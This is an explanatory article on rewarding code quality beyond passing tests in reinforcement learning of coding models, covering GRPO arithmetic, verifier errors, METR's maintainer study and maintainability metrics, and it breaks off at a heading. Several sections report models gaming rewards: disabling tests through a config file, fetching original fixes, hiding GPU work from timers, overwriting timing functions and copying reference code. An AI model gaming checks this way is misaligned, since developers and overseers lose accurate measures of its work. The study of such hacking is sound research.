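# Rewarding code quality beyond passing tests: maintainability, diff size and missing requirements as training signals

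## How coding models are trained by reward

Coding models are language models that write and change computer programs. Their developers first train them to predict text, much of it code, and then train them with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model attempts programming tasks, and a verifier gives each complete attempt (a rollout) a numerical score (the reward). The training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier can be a test suite, a program that analyses code, another language model or a person.

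For code, the reward mostly comes from running the program, because this is easy to automate and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. But a program that passes its tests may still be poor work. It may lack maintainability, which is how easily people or models can later understand and change it. The diff, the lines that a change adds, removes or alters, may be far larger than the task needed. The program may also lack something the user asked for, even if the code that is there runs correctly. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the code-editor company Cursor, lists code quality and readability among the things developers weigh heavily when they judge a coding agent.

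### From an issue to a patch

The standard form of the task comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a collection of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python repositories, each of which holds a project's code and its recorded history. Each problem pairs the code with an issue, which is a written report of a fault or a request for a feature. The model has to resolve the issue by editing the code, and it submits a patch, a file that lists the changes. Tests that the model does not see then determine whether the patch succeeds. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), which describes a repair system for such problems, the patch must pass the tests that reveal the issue without breaking the regression tests, which check behaviour that already worked.

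Training needs a large supply of these tasks, and project histories provide it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that builds the Qwen models, explains the procedure. A developer who fixes an issue submits a pull request (a proposed change for the project's maintainers to review), which often contains both the fix and new tests. The Qwen pipeline splits the merged change into a fix patch and a test patch, restores the repository to its state before the fix, and packages everything in a container with a script that runs the tests. The script has to fail on the faulty repository and pass on the repaired one. If it doesn't, a building agent reworks it.

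Success in such a task therefore means passing a set of tests that somebody wrote to accompany one particular fix. The Qwen team acknowledges that its check shows that the tests run and can distinguish the broken code from the repaired code, but not whether they match what the issue asked for.

### One training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training step runs at Amazon. The trainer takes a task and starts a group of rollouts, each in its own sandbox, an isolated container that holds a copy of the repository. The model reads files, runs commands and makes edits in the sandbox over many turns until it stops. The trainer then extracts the patch, applies it in a separate sandbox opened from the same template, and runs the tests there. A patch that fails the tests or does not apply earns a reward of zero. Once a group has its rewards, the trainer compares them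 and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

Before training, the same system checks that every task's known correct patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two problems from SWE-bench Verified, even though people had selected that subset of 500 problems for clear wording and reliable tests.

Each training step covers many tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes steps of 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or 512 rollouts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used 16 software tasks with 64 attempts at each, or 1,024 rollouts. This takes a lot of computing for repository work. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, notes that every reward requires booting a sandbox and running a test suite after an attempt of tens to hundreds of tool calls. Amazon's system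 created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Rewarding another quality of the code means measuring it at roughly that volume.

### From rewards to adjustments

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the rule that many of these systems use to turn rewards into adjustments, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Older methods train a second model to estimate how much reward an attempt ought to earn. GRPO does without one and compares each rollout with the others at the same task. The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage:

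advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The trainer assigns this same advantage to every token (word or piece of a word) the model produced in the rollout. Training then makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at an issue, and the reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise. The first attempt is a tidy three-line fix that works, the second rewrites two hundred lines and happens to work, the third also works, and the fourth fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing attempt about +0.58 and the failure about −1.73, so training favors the tidy fix and the two-hundred-line rewrite equally.

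If all four patches pass, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero). The model then learns nothing from the task, however much the patches differ.

Within a group, a rollout's advantage depends only on its own reward, so rollouts with equal rewards get equal advantages. A pass/fail reward therefore cannot directly favour one passing solution over another, however large the group is. If sprawling rewrites fail more often than tidy fixes, training over thousands of tasks might still push the model towards tidiness, but only to the extent that tidiness correlates with passing. Training could just as well favour padding if extra checks and fallbacks make a patch slightly more likely to pass.

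Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate that if a model solves a task with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance that all of them succeed or all of them fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight attempts and a 90% success rate, that is 43%. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight. They give no comparable figure for repository tasks, where the share depends on how hard the tasks are for the model.

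Trainers respond by discarding tasks on which the model's attempts all pass or all fail. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely cited variant of GRPO, reports that tasks with only correct attempts become more common as training continues, and its procedure keeps sampling until it has filled the batch with tasks of mixed outcome. *Rufus-Air* removes both the tasks that the model solves reliably and those it never solves. This filtering makes sense if passing is all that counts, but it also removes the tasks that would give a trainer many working solutions to compare for quality. Tasks that models solve every time are also becoming more common. In 2023 the best model that *SWE-bench* tested, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of its issues. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites 73.3% on the Verified subset for Haiku 4.5, a later and smaller model from the same developer. The two figures are not directly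 comparable because the Verified subset has cleaner problems.

The obvious remedy is to add a small quality term to the reward, but dividing by the standard deviation can greatly magnify its effect. In the group where all four attempts pass, deducting 0.02 from the bloated patch gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0.98. The advantages are then +0.58 for each of the other three and −1.73 for the bloated patch, the same as if it had failed. The division magnifies even small differences that are only noise in the quality score. Cursor omits it for this reason, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how small differences in behaviour get a huge weight in groups where every rollout is equally correct. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared training with and without the division on graded rewards, and found faster improvement and a higher peak without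 it. That test used open-ended answers, so the result may not hold for code, although the arithmetic is the same.

### The usual rewards

Rewards for code can be ranked roughly by the result they require: code that compiles or at least parses, runs without crashing, passes some share of its tests, or passes all of them. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program a total of 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything, then awards the remaining 0.4 in proportion to the tests it passes. Rewards can also include a time limit. In the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the reward for contest-style problems depends on the share of hidden tests passed and on whether the program ran out of time or memory.

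Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and found other rewards based on resemblance to a reference solution, how highly the right piece of code ranks in a search, how much of a program a set of tests exercises, and the preferences of people or models. For fixing issues, they still recommend making execution the primary reward wherever tests exist. They also observe that correctness, security, efficiency and readability compete, and that most systems optimise only some of these.

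Trainers can turn test results into a reward in two ways. The binary reward is 1 when every test passes and 0 otherwise, while the pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests that pass. The pass-rate reward could help on hard problems. When no attempt passes every test, the binary reward is zero for all of them and provides no training signal, but the pass-rate reward still ranks them. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ranking helps. They trained three fairly small models on programming-contest problems, changing only the reward.

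The pass-rate reward mostly did not outperform the binary reward. When the study's main model was trained with GRPO, the pass-rate reward gave better results early on, but the lead didn't last. At the end of training, the model solved 40.9% of test problems on the first try with the pass-rate reward and 40.6% with the binary reward. With sixteen tries allowed, it solved 55.6% with the pass-rate reward and 57.6% with the binary reward. On another model, Qwen3-4B, the binary reward gave better results even on the first try, at 46.4% compared with 44.2%.

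Li and colleagues' explanation is that the fraction of tests passed is a poor measure of how close a program is to being correct. In one of their examples, a brute-force program passes 84% of the tests before it runs out of time, so it scores higher than a program with a sound approach and a small mistake. They looked at 392 tasks where no attempt had passed every test. In 225 of them, training would have encouraged an attempt with the wrong approach while discouraging one that needed only a minor repair. A language model judged which attempts were wrong approaches and which were near misses, so the count is approximate. The result comes from contest problems and small models and may not carry over to repository work, but it suggests that a finer-grained reward does not necessarily improve training. The fraction would not help with quality either, because it too gives every fully passing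 solution a score of 1.

### What a verifier can get wrong

All of these rewards are measurable proxies for what someone wants. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that no verifier can be more than a proxy, partly because people often cannot fully say what they want until they see a program that gets it wrong.

A false positive is a bad solution that the verifier accepts. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two measurements of these on SWE-bench. One group of researchers read 251 patches from a single system and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed. Another group studied three systems on the Verified subset and found that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong. In a group of attempts like the one above, each of these wrong patches would receive +0.58. A false negative is a good solution that the verifier rejects, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the code. When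 Yan and colleagues ran the 500 correct reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, 15 got different verdicts, 11 of them when the sandbox had no outgoing network access. *Rufus-Air* removes attempts that failed because of infrastructure problems before it computes advantages, so that they don't lower the group's mean.

The verifier was correct to pass the two-hundred-line rewrite if it is meant to check whether the program works. The rewrite is probably a false positive if the verifier is meant to check whether a maintainer would want the change.

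Reward hacking is raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. One of Amazon's earlier agents used a configuration file for the test framework to bypass the tests, and the trainer now leaves such files out of the patch. The Qwen team counts hacking as a special kind of false positive that the model actively seeks, for instance by fetching the original fix from the internet. Trainers can monitor rollouts for such tricks. DeepSeek also gave reward hacking as its reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning tasks and relying on compilers and fixed test cases for code.

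The Qwen team proposes judging a verifier by its scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A verifier is scalable if it can produce rewards cheaply enough for training, and faithful to the extent that those rewards reflect the user's real intent. It is robust if its verdicts stay reliable across varied inputs and while an improving model is, in effect, searching for weaknesses. The team considers unit tests scalable and relatively robust but able to cover only a small part of intent, model judges scalable and faithful but open to exploitation, and expert reviewers faithful and robust but far too few. These are broad judgements, not measurements, and "relatively robust" overstates the reliability of test suites that an agent could disable with a configuration file. Maintainability, diff size and missing requirements are parts of the user's intent that tests leave out, and any reward for them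 must also be cheap to produce and hard to game.

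## What crash, speed and test rewards fail to see

### Running without a crash

The cheapest way to score a program by running it is to see whether it crashes. A crash nearly always points to a real fault, such as a misspelled name, a missing library or text where the program needed a number. The trainer doesn't need tests or a correct answer to compare with, only some input to run the program on. But here is a Python function that reads a price list and almost never crashes:

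```python
def load_prices(path):
    prices = {}
    try:
        for line in open(path):
            name, price = line.split(",")
            prices[name] = float(price)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return prices
```

The `except` clause catches every error and `pass` discards it. Suppose the third line of a thousand-line file is `desk,1,200`, which has one comma too many. The split fails, the loop ends, and the function returns two prices. The shop that uses the list has no price for 998 products and no error message. Without `try` and `except`, the function would have stopped with an error at the third line, and somebody could have corrected the file. A crash reward gives that better version zero and the silent version full marks, so training on it teaches a model to hide errors. Even the graded scheme in *SecureCodeRL* would give a program like this partial credit before it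 passed any test.

Researchers in automated program repair, who build systems that fix bugs without a programmer, ran into this problem before language models wrote code. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the results of three such systems in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. Some of the tests used to accept patches checked only that the patched program ended with exit code 0, which signals that it finished normally. One of the systems, GenProg, was reported to have fixed 55 bugs, but for 37 of them, none of its patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite.

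### Running fast

A speed reward detects wasted work, for instance a program that compares every item with every other when it could have sorted them first. Trainers normally combine it with a correctness check, so that a fast wrong answer earns nothing. The next function counts the prime numbers up to n, and its answer is right for every n:

```python
def count_primes(n):
    known = {10_000: 1229, 1_000_000: 78498}
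    if n in known:
        return known[n]
    return sum(all(k % d for d in range(2, k)) for k in range(2, n + 1))
```

If the trainer times the function at 10,000 and at 1,000,000, it looks up the stored answer and returns at once. At 999,999 it has no stored answer, so it tries every smaller number as a divisor, which takes tens of billions of divisions.

Timing the function on fresh inputs would expose this trick, but models in training have found subtler ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a model to speed up programs for graphics processors (GPUs). The reward was how many times faster the model's program ran than a reference program. The 250 tasks came from the KernelBench benchmark, whose timer measured only work on the GPU's main stream, one of several queues of work that a GPU can process at once. The model began to write programs that did their work on extra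 streams, which the timer did not measure. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 programs did this, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18-fold, although the computation was no faster. After changing the timer to wait for every stream and closing other loopholes, the team reported a mean speedup of 3.12 times and a median of 1.42.

Some of the other loopholes did not involve streams. Some programs returned an object that looked like a result but did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the timer had stopped. Outside users discovered this loophole on GitHub. Other programs reduced the size of the problem they were supposed to solve. Still others stored a result under the memory address of its input and returned it when a new input had the same address. This sometimes worked because the correctness check tolerated small differences. Li, Wang and colleagues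 write that nobody can anticipate such tricks before training starts. They defended against them with a second model that inspects a program whenever the reward jumps, a database of known tricks for that model to consult, and a cap on how much one high reward can influence training.

Reliable timing also takes a lot of GPU time. The same team gave each candidate program its own GPU, ran it alternately with the reference for 30 minutes, and repeated suspiciously good results on a second GPU. Timing all 512 rollouts in one DeepSeek-R1 training step for 30 minutes each would take 256 GPU-hours.

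Cheating on speed is common in this field. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another benchmark of GPU programs, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total. The largest group, 259 programs, calculated with less numerical precision than the task required and converted the result back at the end. Another 134 overwrote the timing functions to make them report low times. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheat that appeared during training. In one, the program called the library routine it was supposed to replace, then passed the output through a custom routine that only copied it.

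*Kevin* (2025), which describes a model trained for the same kind of work, explains why training amplifies such cheats. A small model that could not yet write a working program would copy the reference program, sometimes inside a try-except statement like the one above. If every honest attempt fails, the copy is the only attempt with a positive reward, and GRPO gives it a very large advantage, about +3.87 for one success in sixteen attempts. Starting from a stronger model reduced the problem but did not end it. The stronger model sometimes sped up only the simple operations in a task and left the computationally heavy one, which was worth optimising, unchanged.

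Even without cheating, a program that runs faster may not do less work. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reran 66 published techniques for improving generated code, ranging from special prompts to further training, on one model, Gemma 4 31B. Of these, 22 aim at efficiency. All 22 produced faster code than a plain single attempt on EffiBench, which measures elapsed time, but only 9 improved the score on EvalPerf, which counts the instructions the processor executes.

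The finding is a reason to be cautious about timing, but it doesn't show that the 13 gains were false. Elapsed time is certainly the noisier measure. Kadam cites a study in which it varied by about 12% between runs, while instruction counts varied by 0.03%. But only 2 of the 44 techniques with other aims ran faster on EffiBench, and noise alone would be unlikely to favour the efficiency techniques so consistently. The two benchmarks also use different problems, and a program can become faster without executing fewer instructions, for example by using memory better. Kadam accepts an efficiency gain only when both measures show it. That seems a sensible rule for a reward too, because GRPO can magnify small differences.

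### Passing the tests

Tests catch what crash and speed checks miss, because they compare a program's output with the output somebody expected. They do so only for the situations that somebody thought to write down. Suppose a club keeps its members in a dictionary indexed by email address, and an issue complains that Ann appears twice in the membership report. She had signed up once as `Ann@x.org` and once as `ann@x.org`. A model submits this patch, which changes only the last line:

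```python
def import_members(rows, members):
    for row in rows:
        members[row["email"]] = row["name"]

def report(members):
    return sorted(set(members.values()))   # was: sorted(members.values())
```

The added `set` removes duplicate names, so a test that imports both spellings and expects a single Ann in the report will pass. But the bug is in `import_members`, which still treats the two spellings as two people and keeps a record for each. A newsletter sent from the same dictionary will reach Ann twice. The patch also adds a bug, because two different members called Ann now appear in the report as one. The older tests will still pass unless one of them includes two people with the same name.

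The proper fix converts the address to lower case during the import. It also changes one line, so a reward for small diffs would not distinguish the two patches either.

### Plausible and correct patches

Program repair has had terms for this difference since at least 2015. The systems that Qi and colleagues examined start from a test suite in which at least one test exposes a bug. They generate many candidate changes to the program, run the tests on each, and keep a candidate that passes. Qi and colleagues call a patch plausible if it produces the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it actually eliminates the defect. They then counted both for the three systems, and for a fourth, Kali, which they built themselves:

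| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

The drop from the first column to the second comes from faulty checking, including tests that looked only at the exit code. The drop from the second to the third matters more here, because the patches in the second column did pass their tests. Most of them removed functionality. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. Some removed critical checks and opened new security holes. Kali only deletes functionality, and it matched or beat the three more elaborate systems on both counts.

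When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, with corrected scripts and additional tests that exposed the wrong patches, it produced no patches at all. They suggest that correct patches may not have been among the changes GenProg could make, or that its search was too weak to find them. GenProg guided its search by the number of tests passed, which helped very little because most of the buggy programs failed only one test. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) found that plausible but incorrect patches also outnumber correct ones in two later systems. An optimiser that stops at the first passing patch is therefore likely to stop at a wrong one.

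Deleting code often passes the tests because no test checks what that code did. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) describes a failing program for which a system modelled on Kali found six patches. All six stopped the program from setting a header, a labelled field in a web message. The response still had the status code the test expected, and no test checked the header, which was now empty. The study also examined how developers had handled the failures for which a deletion passed the tests. In 33 of 52 cases, the fault was in the test suite, not the program.

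An earlier experiment found that people could maintain GenProg's patches as accurately as human-written ones, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues point out that this is less surprising given that most of the patches delete functionality, and they question the value of judging how understandable an incorrect patch is. Code that does less is usually easier to read, so a maintainability score without a sound check of correctness could reward these deletions.

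### What maintainers reject

Language models are much better programmers than GenProg was, and their patches add and change logic as well as removing it. But a patch can still pass its tests without being acceptable. The most direct measurement of this gap is *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.

METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing framework). They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The main analysis uses patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and assumes the maintainers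 would have rejected any patch that failed them.

For each patch, the maintainers decided whether to accept it or request changes, as they would in their normal work. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They could not run the tests or the usual automated style checks, but they knew the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also removed stray debugging files beforehand and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, both of which favoured the models.

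Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% merge rate scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated grader, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

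The low figure for human patches suggests that some refusals were a matter of taste. METR therefore also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of what the grader gave them, so fussiness over final details can't explain the whole gap.

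The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. METR found a gap of 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger figure might reflect the project's standards or just that reviewer's. METR also estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 50 minutes if the automated grader judges the result, or about 8 minutes if maintainers do. Both estimates extrapolate beyond the lengths of most tasks in the benchmark. The merge rate also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this weak evidence. The difference is no longer statistically significant when the comparison includes only models that led the field at their release.

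The maintainers gave a core reason for each refusal. Two categories of reason are functional failures. "Core functionality" means the patch does not resolve the issue or contains bugs, and "breaks other code" means it damages something elsewhere in the project. The third, "code quality", covers verbose code, bad style and departures from the project's standards. METR grouped refusals with no documented reason separately.

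A substantial share of the rejections were for functional failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, a news report on the study, stresses that the agent often had not fixed the underlying problem even though the tests passed. Simon Ritter of the software company Azul observes in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that damage to other code was rare. He thinks the rejections suggest that the projects may have had too few tests, and that many of the quality complaints are matters of the maintainer's opinion.

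Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more core functionality failures among its passing patches. With Claude 4 Opus, the merge rate barely rose, but many patches that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. METR offers these comparisons as qualitative detail, and each rests on a few dozen passing patches per model.

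The two kinds of refusal need different remedies. More thorough tests could in principle catch a patch that leaves the bug in place, which is a false positive even for a verifier meant only to check behaviour. Some of these patches may lack something the issue asked for, which tests can miss if they do not match the request. No test of behaviour will catch a patch that works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions. Only this second group supports adding a separate quality reward, so the full 24 points would overstate what such a reward could recover. However, each refusal has one core reason, and a patch that a maintainer refused as broken may also have been badly written, so the number of refusals for quality is a minimum for the number of patches with quality problems.

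METR cautions that the newest model in its study dates from September 2025 and that later models might do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a reviewer comments, so the study does not compare people and models on equal terms. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are public. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing mergeable code.

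Some signs suggest the gap has since narrowed. Kadam found that among thirteen current models, those that solve more problems also write code with fewer maintainability issues. Kadam also reports a quality penalty of only 1.25 to 7.59 points for the strongest models on FrontierCode, a newer maintainability benchmark. That penalty and METR's gap measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote METR's study, expects gaps of this size to close quickly because capabilities double every few months.

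If METR is right that prompting would fix much of the problem, training on quality looks more promising. GRPO can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some of a model's attempts. A model that writes mergeable code when prompted well will probably also do so occasionally without such a prompt, and a reward that scores those attempts higher can reinforce them.

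## How maintainability is measured

Four of METR's maintainers reviewed 296 patches and judged whether they wanted each one. A single training step can produce 512 patches, so rewarding maintainability at that volume requires a measure that a program can calculate.

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality. According to arc42's online guide *ISO/IEC 25010*, the 2023 edition defines it as how effectively and efficiently the intended maintainers can modify a product. Its parts include analysability, which is how easily maintainers can find the cause of a failure or the code that a change will affect, and modifiability, which is how well they can change the product without introducing defects.

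Maintainability is hard to score because it concerns how much work it will take to make changes that nobody has made yet. Suppose a shop's program has US tax rates written into forty separate functions. This may never cause extra work if the shop doesn't sell abroad, but if it opens in Canada, somebody has to find and change all forty. The amount of work also depends on the maintainer. Code that its author finds obvious may take much longer for a newcomer to change, or for a language model with no memory of having written it.

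Researchers either score features of the code that they expect to make changes expensive, or have somebody make changes and record what happens.

### Scores calculated from the code

Static analysers are programs that examine code without running it. Most of their measures are older than language models, and *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) lists studies that apply these measures to generated code.

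Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, which for ordinary code comes to:

cyclomatic complexity = number of decision points + 1

Every `if`, loop and `case` is a decision point. Three `if` statements in a row therefore get the same score as three inside one another, although the nested ones are harder to follow. The software company SonarSource introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to correct this. A loop, a condition or anything else that interrupts straight-line reading adds 1, plus 1 for every level of nesting around it:

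cognitive complexity = sum of (1 + nesting depth) over all such structures

An `else` adds 1 whatever its depth. A `switch` adds 1 however many cases it has, while cyclomatic complexity counts each case.

Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, count symbols. Operators are symbols such as `>=`, `if` and `return`, and operands are names and constants. If a function has N symbols in total and n different ones, then:

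Halstead volume V = N × log₂ n

The maintainability index combines volume with cyclomatic complexity C and the number of lines L. A common form is:

maintainability index = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L

A higher index is supposed to be better. Some tools rescale it to run from 0 to 100.

Other scores count faults. A duplication detector reports what share of the lines repeat code found elsewhere. Code smells are patterns that often go with poor design, such as a function with ten parameters. A linter checks code against a list of rules, many of them about style, and a type checker warns if, say, a function that should return a number might return nothing. Pylint, a linter for Python, converts its messages into a mark out of ten:

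score = 10 − 10 × (5 × errors + other messages) ÷ statements

To see how these scores behave, take a function that calculates a delivery charge:

```python
def charge(order):
    if order.items:
        if order.country == "US":
            if order.total >= 50:
                return 0
            else:
                return 5
        else:
            return 15
    else:
        return 0
```

A reviewer might ask the author to flatten it:

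```python
def charge(order):
    if not order.items:
        return 0
    if order.country != "US":
        return 15
    if order.total >= 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

It is also possible to pack the same logic into one expression:

```python
def charge(order):
    return 0 if not order.items else 15 if order.country != "US" else 0 if order.total >= 50 else 5
```

All three always return the same charge. The Halstead volumes below count keywords, comparison signs and dots as operators; tools differ slightly on this.

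| Measure | Nested | Flat | One expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 11 | 8 | 2 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Halstead volume | 123 | 114 | 117 |
| Maintainability index | 106 | 112 | 134 |

The clean-up cuts cognitive complexity by two thirds, but cyclomatic complexity stays the same because every version makes the same three decisions. The single expression has twice the cognitive complexity of the flat version, yet it has easily the best maintainability index of the three. Its whole lead comes from the line count, since going from eight lines to two adds 16.2 × ln 4, or about 22 points. A model trained on this index could raise its reward by removing line breaks.

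Maintainability measures also disagree on real projects. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared code from 20 models with human solutions to the same tasks. Fifteen of the models scored better than the human code on Pylint, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models have learned surface conventions but not simple structure. The models also changed fewer lines than the human developers, which suggests that keeping a diff small can conflict with good structure. Kadam cites another study, *MaintainCoder*, in which the maintainability index and cyclomatic complexity moved in opposite directions.

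### Do the scores predict human effort?

In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) reused data from ten experiments in which people had read code, covering 427 snippets and about 24,000 individual evaluations. They calculated the cognitive complexity of each snippet and correlated it with how well readers had understood it.

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Snippets | Average correlation | Range |
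|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers about the code | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy it was | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity in a scanner | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

People took longer to read snippets with high cognitive complexity and found them harder, but made hardly any more mistakes. Muñoz Barón and colleagues think readers may have compensated by spending more time. The correlation of 0.54 with reading time is substantial for such a simple score, but it leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, and the range across experiments is very wide.

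Less evidence supports the older measures. In an experiment by Scalabrino and colleagues, which Muñoz Barón and colleagues include in their data, 63 professional developers read 50 Java snippets. The researchers tested 121 metrics, including line count and cyclomatic complexity. Only one correlated with reading time even weakly, at 0.11, and only eight correlated with the developers' ratings, the strongest at −0.13. A later reanalysis of the data found that combinations of metrics did slightly better. These results come from one experiment, while the result for cognitive complexity is an average over several, so its advantage may be smaller than the figures suggest.

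This evidence covers only reading code, while maintenance also involves finding the right file among hundreds and changing it safely. Six of the ten experiments tested only students, and most of the snippets were tiny, with a median cognitive complexity of 3 or less in seven experiments.

Another objection to nearly all of these scores is that they mostly track length. A longer function has room for more branches and symbols, and the maintainability index includes the line count outright. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports an average cyclomatic complexity of 3.48 for human Java functions and between 1.83 and 2.35 for those of various models. The model-written functions are also much shorter, at 60 to 77 tokens compared with 120. Their complexity is 53% to 68% of the human figure, and their length is 50% to 64%. Reading time could also depend on length, and a plain correlation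 between reading time and cognitive complexity cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of length.

The largest test of this objection is *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which covers 787,562 pairs of human and AI-written functions. According to Kadam's summary, complexity metrics carried little signal after the researchers controlled for size. Length still matters for maintenance because someone has to read all the code, but a trainer can reward shorter code by counting lines, without a complexity formula. Both scores are best when a function is almost empty, so the benchmark that accompanies the study excludes outputs whose average function length and Halstead volume are both under 10% of the human version's.

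### Letting an agent change the code

A more direct test is to have somebody modify the code. Human developers are too slow and expensive to do this thousands of times, so researchers use coding agents.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, built a two-step version of this test from 1,377 existing repository tasks. For each task, they first deleted the bodies of the relevant functions and asked a model to write them again. They kept the result only if it passed the project's existing tests and did not already fix the benchmark issue. The model then tried to fix that issue twice, once starting from its own functions and once from the original human ones. The issue and the tests were the same both times, so a difference in success should come from the inherited code.

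The four models did worse on their own code than on human code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer professional tasks. Each model had only one attempt per condition, and some comparisons used as few as 16 tasks, so the individual figures are unreliable. The overall pattern is more convincing. In 454 cases the model succeeded from only one of the two starting points, and in 64.3% of these it was the human code. If authorship made no difference, the share would be about half.

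Patel and colleagues tested whether the usual scores could predict which starting point would do better. For cyclomatic complexity, cognitive complexity, Halstead volume and line count in the inherited code, the odds ratios ranged from 0.92 to 1.03, where 1 means no association. The margins of error were wide (0.53 to 1.61 for cyclomatic complexity), so a moderate effect is possible. The clearest predictor in the inherited code was whether the model had changed how a function checks its input or handles errors, for instance by returning nothing where the human version raised an error. Such a change multiplied the odds that only the human version would succeed by 1.83. The `load_prices` function above has the same kind of change, which could equally be called a correctness problem that the first tests missed. A model judge traced only 20.6% of the failures it examined to such a change, and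 most of the rest remain unexplained.

### SlopCodeBench

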